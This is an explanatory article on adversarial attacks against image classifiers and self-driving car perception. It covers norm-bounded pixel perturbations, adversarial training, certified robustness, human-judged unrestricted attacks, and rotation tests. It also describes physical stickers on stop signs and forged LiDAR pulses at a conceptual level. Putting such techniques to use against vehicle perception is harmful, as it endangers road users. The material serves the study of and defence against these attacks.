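# Adversarial attacks beyond small pixel changes: content edits, physical objects and the sensors of self-driving cars

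## Image classifiers, small perturbations and how a self-driving car sees

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has made or chosen so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known kind is a photograph with tiny changes to its pixels. People don't see the changes, but an image-recognition program that identified the object correctly in the original photograph misidentifies it in the altered one, often with high confidence. Researchers have studied such pictures since 2013, and most have required the change to stay below a small fixed size. Attacks that meet this requirement are called norm-bounded, after the mathematical norms that measure the change.

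Someone who wants to deceive a real camera has no reason to keep pixel changes within a norm bound. They can repaint an object, put up a poster or shine a light, or they can attack the other sensors that many cars carry. Norm-bounded attacks are still the place to start, because the field's vocabulary, standard attack and main defences all grew out of them.

### What a classifier and a detector output

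An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, one brightness value for each of three colours at every pixel. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is a list of 150,528 numbers. The classifier computes a score for each category on a fixed list, then converts the scores into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat these values as probabilities, and the label is the category with the highest value. Researchers often use three picture collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (very small photographs in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 categories).

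A street scene contains many objects at once, so a self-driving car needs an object detector, which outputs a list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence value. The software drops every box whose confidence falls below a threshold. An attack can therefore remove a pedestrian from the list by lowering the confidence enough, without making the detector mistake the person for something else. A hiding attack makes a real object go undetected, and an appearing attack makes the system detect something that is not there.

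### How researchers found adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified picture, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce that label. The exact change is hard to compute, so they approximated it numerically. This method worked on every network and picture they tried. For example, they made AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, label randomly chosen photographs as ostriches, even though the altered photographs looked just like the originals.

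Random noise does far less damage than a deliberately chosen change, so the direction of a change matters much more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still got 51% right. A deliberately chosen change about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that small perturbations work because their effects add up across many pixel values. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of those 150,528 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and the weights average 0.01 in size. An attacker shifts every value by 4/255, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each shift changes the score very little, but together they move it by about 24. With only three pixel values, the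 same method would move the score by less than 0.0005. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same effect to occur.

The argument led to an attack that needs very little computation. Training uses a loss, a number that rises as the network gives less probability to the right label. An attacker can use the gradient of the loss to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss. The attack then changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss, in a single step. On MNIST, this gave one network an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

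### The size of a change

Take a picture of three grey pixels with brightness 100, 150 and 200 on a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker changes them to 103, 150 and 196, so the differences are 3, 0 and −4. Researchers commonly measure such a change in three ways:

- The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed. Here it is 2.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, √(3² + 0² + 4²) = 5.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, which is 4.

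Whether an attack counts as small depends on the norm. Adding 4 to every pixel of a three-pixel image gives an L-infinity norm of 4, an L0 norm of 3 and an L2 norm of about 6.9. Darkening one pixel from 200 to 100 gives an L0 norm of only 1, but L2 and L-infinity norms of 100. Papers usually rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 4 becomes 4/255.

All pictures within a distance ε (epsilon) of the original form a "ball" around it. This ball is round under the L2 distance, but under L-infinity it is a box, because each pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others. Researchers hope that everything inside the ball looks the same to people, though Carlini and Wagner warned early on that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

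An attack then becomes a search inside the ball for the picture with the highest loss:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's internal parameters and L the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this formula the common framework for attack and defence. Their search method, projected gradient descent, repeats the single-step attack with smaller steps:

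1. Start from a random point inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient and move every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the picture has left the ball, move it back to the nearest point inside, then return to step 2.

A search like this could get stuck at a poor answer, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of several pictures. The searches ended in many different places, but with nearly equal losses. This is good evidence that other gradient-based searches would do little better, although it doesn't rule out a rare picture in the ball with a much higher loss.

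### Training against attacks, and proving that none exists

In adversarial training, each step attacks the current network and then adjusts its parameters to lower the loss on the attacked pictures. The procedure therefore minimises over θ the loss that the attacker maximises over δ. On CIFAR-10, with each value allowed to move by 8/255, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly and 45.8% under their hardest attack. Scores have risen considerably since then. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) lists a best CIFAR-10 model with 93.6% on unaltered pictures and 75.28% under attack, and a best ImageNet model with 78.8% on unaltered pictures and 62.12% under attack at the tighter limit of 4/255. Both models date from 2024, as do the newest entries on the public leaderboard Bunzel used. Robust models are less accurate on unaltered pictures, where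 the leaderboard's ImageNet models average 8.5 percentage points below ordinary models of the same design. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that adversarial training makes a classifier robust only to norm-bounded changes.

Another weakness of accuracy under attack is that it depends on the attack used. Defensive distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then designed new attacks that succeeded every time. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences without proofs, all from one 2018 conference and all designed for attackers with full knowledge of the model. They reduced the accuracy of six to roughly zero and partly broke a seventh. Certified robustness aims to avoid this cycle of new defences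 and new attacks. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to a given picture within a stated radius can alter its label.

One way to obtain a certificate is randomised smoothing. The program makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most frequent label. A small adversarial change can hardly shift a vote taken over such large noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the label cannot change within an L2 radius of

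R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the vote for the leading label and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R is about 0.64. The shares are estimates from samples, so the guarantee holds with very high probability and not with certainty.

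The alternative is to build a network whose output provably cannot change faster than a known rate K as its input changes. In the simplest case, with two categories, the decision cannot flip within a distance equal to the winning margin divided by K. This guarantee is certain, but it reduces accuracy. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks up to two billion parameters and certified correct answers for 22.4% of ImageNet pictures at an L2 radius of 1, against 14.2% for an earlier network of the same kind. Cohen and colleagues reached 37% at that radius with smoothing seven years earlier. These percentages are low, and the radius is small. An L2 radius of 1 lets an attacker change 1,000 pixels by only about 8 levels out of 255 each.

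### What the attacker knows

Figures like these mean little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Athalye and colleagues give the example of a defence that should hold when the L2 change is below 5 and the attacker has full knowledge of the network. This is a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the network's design and parameters and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the network and can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs.

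Black-box attacks are possible largely because of transfer, which means that an attack made on one model can also work on another. Szegedy and colleagues noticed this at the outset, when they trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training pictures and attacked one of them. The other got only 5.9% of the resulting pictures wrong. When they enlarged the change by about two thirds, its error rose to 43%, while random noise of the same size caused 2.7%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the idea to other kinds of machine-learning model and described black-box attacks on commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. An attacker can also train a substitute model to imitate the target's answers and develop the attack on that.

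Attacks transferred from another network are usually weaker than those made with direct access to the target. A seven-step white-box attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 50.0%. When the attack images were made on an independently trained copy instead, the network's accuracy was 64.2%. With images made on a copy that had ordinary training, it was 86.0%, only slightly below its accuracy on unaltered images. Someone attacking a commercial car will probably have closer to black-box access, unless they buy one and reverse-engineer its software.

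### From sensors to steering

A camera records the colour and brightness of incoming light. Of a self-driving car's usual sensors, only the camera provides the data needed to read a sign or tell a red traffic light from a green one. It does not measure distance, so software has to estimate that from apparent size, motion or a second camera. Darkness and glare degrade the image. A good printed photo of a pedestrian can also produce much the same pixels as a real pedestrian.

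LiDAR sends out laser pulses and calculates distance from the time their reflections take to return, which is about 200 nanoseconds for an object 30 metres away. A full scan produces a point cloud, the set of 3D points that reflected the pulses. LiDAR works at night and measures shape well, but it records no colour, and its points get sparser with distance, so a faraway person may appear as only a handful of them. Very dark or mirror-like surfaces return little light to the sensor, and fog and heavy rain scatter the pulses. The calculated distance is also correct only if the returning pulse is the sensor's own, and attackers can forge one.

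Radar does something similar with radio waves, which pass through fog and rain much better than light does. The shift in the echo's frequency also shows how fast an object is approaching. However, an ordinary car radar gives only a coarse idea of direction and outline, and it has trouble telling a stopped car from a bridge or a metal sign.

The classic driving program handles these measurements in stages. Detectors find objects in the data. Sensor fusion combines the data or detections from several sensors into one description of the scene, at an earlier or later stage depending on the design. A tracker then links detections over time, so that detections of a car at slightly different positions become one car with a speed. Trackers commonly accept a new object only after several consistent detections, and keep an object for a short while after it drops out of view. Planning software predicts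 where the objects will go and computes a path and a speed for the car. Control software turns these into steering, braking and acceleration. The cycle repeats many times a second with new measurements as the car moves. Some newer systems use one large network for several of these stages, or for all of them from camera to path.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers on robots, vehicles and related AI systems, describes perception as the innermost layer and argues that its errors grow as they spread outward. That can happen, but the staged design can also stop errors. A tracker may ignore a false object that appears in only one frame, and a second sensor may still detect a car that the camera missed.

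The human's role when perception fails depends on the product. Driver assistance steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over at any moment. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls this Level 2. Its sensors are often cameras alone or cameras with radar, and an attentive driver may correct a mistake if there is time. A driverless vehicle, Level 4 in the same scheme, operates within set areas and conditions, and nobody is responsible for watching the road. Most developers give such vehicles cameras, LiDAR and radar, though some rely on cameras. If perception fails, the vehicle's own software has to detect the failure and bring the vehicle to a safe stop.

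## What counts as an attack without a norm bound

The size limit in a norm-bounded attack also prevents an attacker from simply replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, which the classifier would correctly label "dog". Most researchers who have tried to define the wider class of attacks rely on human judges to rule out such substitutions, but they disagree about what to ask the judges and what to do when the judges are unsure.

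### One correct definition and one usable one

In the slides for a 2018 talk, Athalye and colleagues gave two definitions of adversarial examples. The first is "inputs specifically crafted to fool a neural network", which they called correct but hard to formalise. A program can't check whether a network's label is wrong unless someone supplies the right one. The second is the norm-bounded attack, in which a misclassified x′ lies within distance ε of the original input x. They called this definition easy to formalise but not complete.

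The second definition is easy to use because the altered picture keeps the original's label. If x is a labelled photograph of a stop sign and x′ is almost identical, then x′ also shows a stop sign, and nobody has to check. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this label propagation. They add that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant norm-bounded examples as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, so the account is first-hand. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe robustness inside the ball as necessary but not sufficient, since a classifier that is robust there may still fail elsewhere.

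A norm bound excludes almost every possible picture. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel of a 229-by-229 greyscale picture by up to 16 brightness levels. Each pixel can then take about 32 of its 256 values, or one eighth, so the norm ball, the set of pictures the attacker can reach, holds roughly one in 8⁵²⁴⁴¹ of all pictures of that size. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) uses a count of this kind to argue that the balls around all 40,152 pictures in an ImageNet test set cover a vanishingly small share of the possibilities. The count exaggerates the problem, since nearly all possible pictures are meaningless static. A more telling example, from Gilmer and colleagues, is a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel. People hardly notice the shift, but for most photographs it is a large change under any of the usual norms.

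### Human judgement in place of the ball

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, wrote down a formal definition close to the first one on the slides:

unrestricted adversarial examples = { x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }

Here f(x) is the classifier's label for a picture x, o(x) is the label that people give it, and O is the set of pictures that look realistic to people. Any picture in O counts if people and the classifier label it differently. The formula contains no original picture and no distance. Norm-bounded examples are a subset, because they meet the same condition and also lie within ε of a test picture that the classifier gets right. In an example from Song and colleagues, an attacker could replace a stop sign with a specially made one in another size and typeface, and it would count as long as people still recognised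 it as a stop sign.

To find o(x), Song and colleagues showed each picture to five paid online workers and took the majority label. Workers could also click "N/A" if a picture looked illegitimate or belonged to no category. On ordinary MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the official labels. Song and colleagues then used a generative model to produce new digits, and the target classifier got all of them wrong. Without the workers' votes, the attack would have seemed to succeed every time. In one test, workers confirmed 96.3% of the pictures meant as an 8 but only 57.3% of those meant as a 1.

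Later papers defined O differently. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) allows any picture that people can recognise, realistic or not. *Provable Unrestricted Adversarial Training without Compromise with Generalizability* (2023) requires the picture to come from the same probability distribution as other pictures of its category. This definition makes proofs easier, but nobody knows the exact distribution of, say, all photographs of dogs.

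Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, set three conditions for an attack without a norm bound. People must give the altered picture the same label as the original, the model must mislabel it, and people must rate it about as unmodified as real pictures. The definition excludes pictures made from scratch because they have no original to compare with. The researchers asked 346 people to rate real photographs and the output of six published attacks on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and allowed an average gap of 0.2 points between the two. All six attacks far exceeded that gap. The best averaged −0.52, against 0.59 for the real photographs in the same experiment, and the worst averaged −1.69 against 1.03. The target was an adversarially trained network, which may have forced the attacks to make more visible changes than an ordinary network would.

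Recognising what a picture shows is therefore different from believing it is real. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports results on both for computer-generated scenes and objects. Majority votes matched the intended label for 99.2% of 4,800 adversarial pictures. In the realism test, the generator's unaltered pictures scored 74.7%, and adversarial pictures with a changed style scored 70.8%.

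For street scenes, it makes sense to require only that people can still recognize the object. A driver may well notice that someone has defaced a stop sign, but the sign still means "stop". An unrestricted attack can then make a change of any size, as long as people still agree on the right answer.

People are not perfect judges either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that some adversarial examples appear to fool people who have very little time to look. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) cites "the dress", a photograph famous because viewers could not agree on the dress's colours. In such a case o(x) has no single value, so the formula cannot be used to decide whether an input counts as an attack.

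### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues, most of them at Google, tried to turn the human-judged definition into a contest with prizes. Defenders would submit a program that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. It could abstain on any picture an attacker sent, but it had to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs correctly, so that a program that always abstained could not win. A single confident mistake would break the defence. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money.

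*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) describes a white-box contest, in which attackers would get the defender's code and trained model. They could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, including new photographs, 3D renderings, composites and generated images. At least three people would judge each picture, and all of them would have to be certain that it showed one of the two objects and not the other. The object would also have to fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off. Photorealistic renderings would be allowed, but not drawings or toys.

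These rules exclude a bird riding a bicycle, an aerial view of a park and random noise, because an answer can't clearly be wrong when a picture has two right answers or no obvious one. The organisers also wanted to make the task as easy as possible for defenders, and they suspected that a program could avoid all confident mistakes only on unambiguous tasks. As a result, the contest is very different from a real street, where a pedestrian may be far away or half hidden behind a parked car. Even with only two categories, the wording was open to dispute. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists questions to the organisers that include requests to define "occluded" and to say which of the supplied pictures were unambiguous.

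The full contest apparently never opened. In the warm-up before it, defences faced three fixed attacks, two that searched for pixel changes and one that rotated and shifted the picture. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a defence that scored 100% against all three. According to a copy of the project's page on Ecosyste.ms, the organisers were checking this result in April 2020 and preparing to launch the main contest. The code last changed on 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue's listing *unrestricted adversarial examples*, which was updated in December 2025.

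The perfect warm-up score is weak evidence of how the defence would have done against attackers who could send any picture. Brown and colleagues had shown that a few lines of code could stop both pixel attacks without improving the classifier. Their code added random noise to the picture and rounded the output scores to 0 or 1, which hid the information the attacks needed.

In 2021, Alibaba and Tsinghua University held a competition for unrestricted attacks on ImageNet classifiers. Alibaba Security's *CVPR-2021 AIC Phase VI Track2* (2021) lists 1,559 teams and a prize of $100,000.

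### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

Requiring that people still agree on the right answer is only one possible constraint, and whether it fits depends on the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues argued that researchers should start from a plausible attacker and derive the rules from there. They first consider the attacker's goal, which may be one particular error, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit (a targeted attack), or any error at all (an untargeted attack). An attacker's knowledge ranges from full access to the model to black-box access with a limited number of queries.

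It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train on them. Most research on defences assumes that the defender publishes a model first and the attacker then studies it. In spam filtering, both sides keep adapting, so there is no final move.

For the attacker's constraints, Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five cases:

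| Constraint | Who picks the starting point? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation: nobody can tell the result from the original | Not the attacker | Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing one |
| Content-preserving perturbation: any change that keeps the content | Not the attacker | A pirate crops or re-films a pay-per-view boxing match to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input: anything that looks or sounds genuine to a person | The attacker | A banned visitor wears a disguise that gets past face recognition and the guards |
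| Content-constrained input: anything that carries the required content | The attacker | A spammer writes an email that still delivers its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input: anything at all | The attacker | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

Norm-bounded attacks come closest to the first row, the only one without a real example. Attackers often benefit from being hard to notice, but Gilmer and colleagues could find no product or service where an attack had to be indistinguishable from an original to work at all. The bird-or-bicycle contest belongs in the fourth row, since any bird would do. Tampering with the stop sign at a particular junction belongs in the second, because the attacker has to start from that sign and drivers must still recognise it. The definition of an unrestricted attack given above covers both cases.

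The people in these examples also have different roles. Viewers of the pirated match are on the attacker's side and willingly accept a cropped picture. The guards are opponents, and a change that makes them suspicious ends the attack. In a driverless car there may be nobody watching the road, so a change that any human driver would find bizarre could still work. A panel's ratings of how natural a picture looks are therefore relevant when guards are present, but may be irrelevant for the empty car.

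### Picture, scene and measurement

Gilmer and colleagues treat the need to carry out an attack in the physical world separately from these five constraints. It helps to separate the remaining terms in the same way, because "unrestricted" describes how much an attacker may change, while the other three describe what the attacker changes.

A content-based edit is an unrestricted change to what an image shows, such as its colours, textures, shapes or style. For example, an attacker might turn a green wall blue in a photograph. A physical attack uses an object, a pattern or light to change the scene before any sensor records it. Painting the actual wall blue would be a physical attack, even if the resulting photograph were identical to the edited one. Unlike the edited image, which only has to work once, the painted wall has to work from many distances and angles and in changing daylight.

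A sensor attack corrupts the measurement. For example, an attacker can send false laser pulses into a LiDAR so that it detects a surface where the scene has none. Projecting a picture of a pedestrian onto the road is a physical attack, because anyone standing there can see the light and the camera records it correctly.

### Hard cases

A sticker on a stop sign changes few pixels but may change them completely, from red to white or black, so it can count as a small change under the L0 norm but not under L-infinity. The number of changed pixels also depends on the car's distance from the sign, and grows about fourfold when that distance halves. The picture qualifies as an attack under Song and colleagues' definition, which doesn't depend on the number of changed pixels, because people read "stop" and the classifier returns something else. It would probably not qualify under Fazlija and colleagues'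 definition, because people can see that someone has altered the sign.

An attacker could 3D-print a traffic cone whose surface deviates from an ordinary cone by at most 2 cm. This bound applies to the object's shape, not to what the sensors record. A small dent alters the shading, and a pixel along the outline can switch from orange plastic to grey road. A laser pulse that would have hit the edge of an ordinary cone may miss this one and return from a wall far behind. In a closely related situation, Fazlija and colleagues count an attack as unrestricted if no norm limits the change to the input, even when the attacker keeps to a limit in some other space, such as the internal code of an image generator. By that rule, the cone is unrestricted in pixel space, and a guarantee about pixel changes does not cover it. A human judge can confirm that it still looks like a traffic cone, but has to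 measure it to check the 2 cm limit.

If a sign is so damaged that people can't read it, neither definition counts the picture as an adversarial example, whatever the classifier answers. Song and colleagues' workers would click "N/A", and the contest's judges would reject the picture. When people disagree about a sign, the result depends on the voting rule. If three of five people still read "stop", the picture passes a majority vote but fails the contest's rule of unanimity. The result also depends on what the judges are shown and asked. Someone who can't read a close-up of the scratched surface may still recognise the octagon in a view of the whole junction and know that a car should stop. For road safety, it is better to ask whether a car should stop than what the sign says, and a car has to cope with missing and illegible signs anyway.

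An ordinary photograph that a model gets wrong is an adversarial example under Song and colleagues' formula, which doesn't require an attacker. It does not fit the first definition on the 2018 slides, because nobody crafted it. Fazlija and colleagues also exclude it, since they require an altered version of a picture that the model originally got right. For Gilmer and colleagues, it matters who supplied the picture. An attacker who searches through unaltered photographs and submits one that the model gets wrong has carried out a simple attack. Gilmer and colleagues describe users of an app that recognises hot dogs who fooled it with pictures of a granola bar and a traffic cone. Judges can establish that the label is wrong, but they can't tell from the picture whether anyone chose it to cause harm.

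The five co-authors did not fully agree on what follows from this. The paper's general position is that a defence which increases errors on ordinary pictures should be assumed to make a system less secure. Goodfellow objected that it matters more whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. His objection seems right for deliberate attacks on a car, but a pedestrian the car fails to detect is in the same danger whether or not an attacker caused the error.

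A forged laser pulse is the hardest case for any definition based on human labels. People at the roadside can't see it, since car LiDARs generally use infrared light, and a single distance reading has no appearance to judge. A person could view the whole point cloud on a screen, but if the false points are arranged like the back of a car, that person may label them "car", just as the detector does. Then o(x) equals f(x), and the formula doesn't count the attack even though it succeeded.

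*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) defines the oracle as whatever process produces the true labels for a task, which is often, but not necessarily, a group of people. For a sensor attack, then, the true label has to come from the scene rather than from the data the attacker has corrupted. For a LiDAR, that label is what stands on the road and how far away it is. A person at the scene can confirm that the lane is empty, and a second, trusted instrument can check the distances. Similarly, in malware research, an altered program counts as a successful attack only if it still does its damage, regardless of how it looks to a person.

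## Why robustness to small pixel changes does not cover these attacks

A network can resist every norm-bounded attack in its tests and still fail when someone tilts a picture, tints it or covers part of it with a sticker. The argument that robustness to small changes does not cover such attacks has three premises:

1. A guarantee or a training method covers only the set of changes that it names.
2. Many changes that leave the right answer untouched lie outside any norm ball small enough to be usable.
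3. A network trained inside the ball learns nothing that must hold outside it.

Robustness inside the ball therefore gives no assurance about unrestricted attacks. A network may still withstand an attack that nobody trained it for, but how often it does has to be measured and varies a lot from attack to attack.

### What a guarantee covers

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) describes the attacker's options with a function N. For each picture x, N(x) is the set of pictures that the attacker may submit in its place. The risk of a classifier f is then

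L_N(f) = average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) ]

where y is the correct label and ℓ the loss. For a norm-bounded attack, N(x) is the ball around x. Suppose a defender trains against a set S, and the attacker turns out to have a larger set T that contains all of S. The paper calls this an unforeseen adversary. The maximum over a larger set can't be smaller, so L_T is at least as high as L_S, and nothing in the formula limits how much higher it can be.

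Certificates have the same scope. If randomised smoothing gives a picture a certified radius of 0.64, the certificate does not cover a change of size 0.65. A defender can certify a different set of changes, such as all stickers up to a stated size. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) aims to give formal guarantees for changes to meaning-related features. But any such proof also applies only to the set of changes it defines.

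The third premise holds because adversarial training computes the loss only on pictures inside the balls around the training pictures. Two networks that give the same outputs everywhere inside those balls have the same training loss, even if they disagree about every other picture. In practice, networks vary smoothly enough for some robustness to extend beyond the balls, though sometimes very little does. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that an MNIST network trained to withstand L-infinity changes of 0.3 has hardly any robustness to changes of 0.4.

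### A brightened photograph

Take a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and brighten it by adding 20 levels out of 255 to each of its 150,528 values. (Assume that no value starts above 235, so none hits the maximum.) People see a slightly lighter version of the same photograph. The size of the change is

L-infinity: 20/255

L2: √150,528 × 20/255 ≈ 388 × 0.078 ≈ 30

Common training bounds are far smaller than this change. The four main ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* were trained with an L-infinity bound of 4/255 at this picture size, and a bound of 3 is common for L2. The brightened photograph's distance from the original is five times the first bound and ten times the second.

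The same calculation shows how far each bound lets an attacker brighten every pixel equally. An L-infinity bound of 4/255 allows 4 levels, and an L2 bound of 3 allows just under 2. The certified ImageNet results in the first section used an L2 radius of 1, which allows about two thirds of a level. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so a certificate with that radius doesn't cover even a one-level brightening of the whole image.

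Most classifiers probably still recognise the brightened photograph, because photographs in their training data vary in exposure. It is only an example of a change that falls outside the norm ball. An attacker who isn't confined to the ball can also tint some regions and darken others, and can search for a combination that fools the classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep-learning theory, calls the norm ball "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

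Physical attacks usually fall even further outside the range of small pixel changes. Suppose a white sticker on a red stop sign covers 50 by 50 pixels of the picture and raises the green and blue values there by 200 levels. The L-infinity size of this change is 200/255 and the L2 size is about 55. A forged laser pulse changes no pixels, so the camera picture stays at distance zero from the original. Any guarantee for the camera's network still holds, even though the LiDAR detects a car that isn't there.

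### Why a larger ball is no cure

Raising the bound until the brightened photograph fits inside can also admit images that show a different object. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photograph, an L2 change of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry in another, a change of 22. A ball with a radius of 30 around the goldfinch photograph therefore contains the pineapple version too, and a network that kept the same label everywhere in the ball would have to label the pineapple a goldfinch. L-infinity has the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which a change of only 16/255 made a photograph of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet category.

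They call errors like the pineapple invariance-based adversarial examples, meaning that the right answer changes but the network's answer doesn't. In the more familiar sensitivity-based kind, the network changes its answer when it should have kept it. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives a picture a different true label. If some harmless changes are larger than ε*, no bound on the size of changes works, because a bound below ε* doesn't cover those harmless changes and a bound above it rewards the network for keeping its answer when the true label has changed.

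The dilemma would disappear if we measured distance so that every picture with the same label as x was closer to x than any picture with another label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label every new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

The researchers used MNIST to test whether real networks make invariance errors. For each of 100 handwritten digits, a program found the most similar training picture of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to look more like it, within a fixed bound. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones, and a change counted as a success if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. With an L-infinity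 bound of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of its digits and the human editor on 88%. With the L0 norm, which counts changed pixels, the program succeeded on 55% by altering about 26 of a picture's 784 pixels.

One of the networks they tested came with a certificate, a proof that it would keep the correct label on 87% of test digits under any L-infinity change up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, the network returned the original label 96% of the time, but it matched the labels people gave the altered versions only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it only shows that the network's label doesn't change, and the designers had assumed that the correct label wouldn't change either.

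Adversarial training made these errors more common. Among digits that people relabelled after a change of at most 0.3, a network with ordinary training matched the new label 33% of the time, while one adversarially trained for that bound never did. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to MNIST digits being centred and upright, which lets crude statistics predict the label. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and survives large pixel changes, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training pictures reduced the problem, although networks trained for large bounds still did worse than an undefended one.

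A bound of 0.4 is very large for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, since a bound of 0.5 would let an attacker turn any digit into an even grey square. The usual ImageNet bound of 4/255 is about 0.016, and a change that small hardly ever alters what a photograph shows. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks had become robust to large changes. Their result is therefore a good argument against trying to make ImageNet models safe by raising the bound, though a poor one against the models now in use.

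Networks without any defence can show a more extreme form of the same insensitivity. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a white-box search that alters a picture as much as possible without changing the label the network gives it. The search turned recognisable objects into coloured noise, and the network still gave the original label every time, with a confidence of about 1.0. On CIFAR-10, the changes reached an L2 size of about 16, as large as the content of the picture. Since people would give the noise no label, these pictures fall outside Tramèr and colleagues' definition, which requires a new label that people accept.

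### Tests on rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues tested networks on rotated and shifted pictures, which is about the simplest change that exceeds the limit on pixel changes. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width and height, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. A rotation and shift have only three adjustable numbers in total, so the researchers could try 775 combinations on every picture and count the network as wrong if any of them fooled it.

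Rotations and shifts cut the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 92.6% to 2.8%, and that of a network adversarially trained against L-infinity changes from 80.2% to 6.0%. On MNIST, norm-based training made the network more vulnerable to rotations and shifts. The adversarially trained network fell from 98.7% to 1.2%, while the ordinary one still classified 26.0% of images correctly. When Engstrom and colleagues combined rotations and shifts with norm-bounded changes, the losses in accuracy roughly added up, which suggests that the two weaknesses are largely separate.

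The attacker needs no knowledge of the network's internals for this. Trying ten random combinations of angle and shift per picture and keeping the worst reduced the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 19.4%. A gradient search, the standard method for small pixel changes, only reduced it to 33.2%, because the loss has many low peaks as the angle and shift vary, and the search gets stuck on them. A defender who tested only with gradients would have overestimated the network's robustness more than fivefold.

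Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a black border around each picture, wide enough that rotation cut off no corners. The accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network trained on such bordered pictures still fell to 6.6%, so missing corners do not explain the errors.

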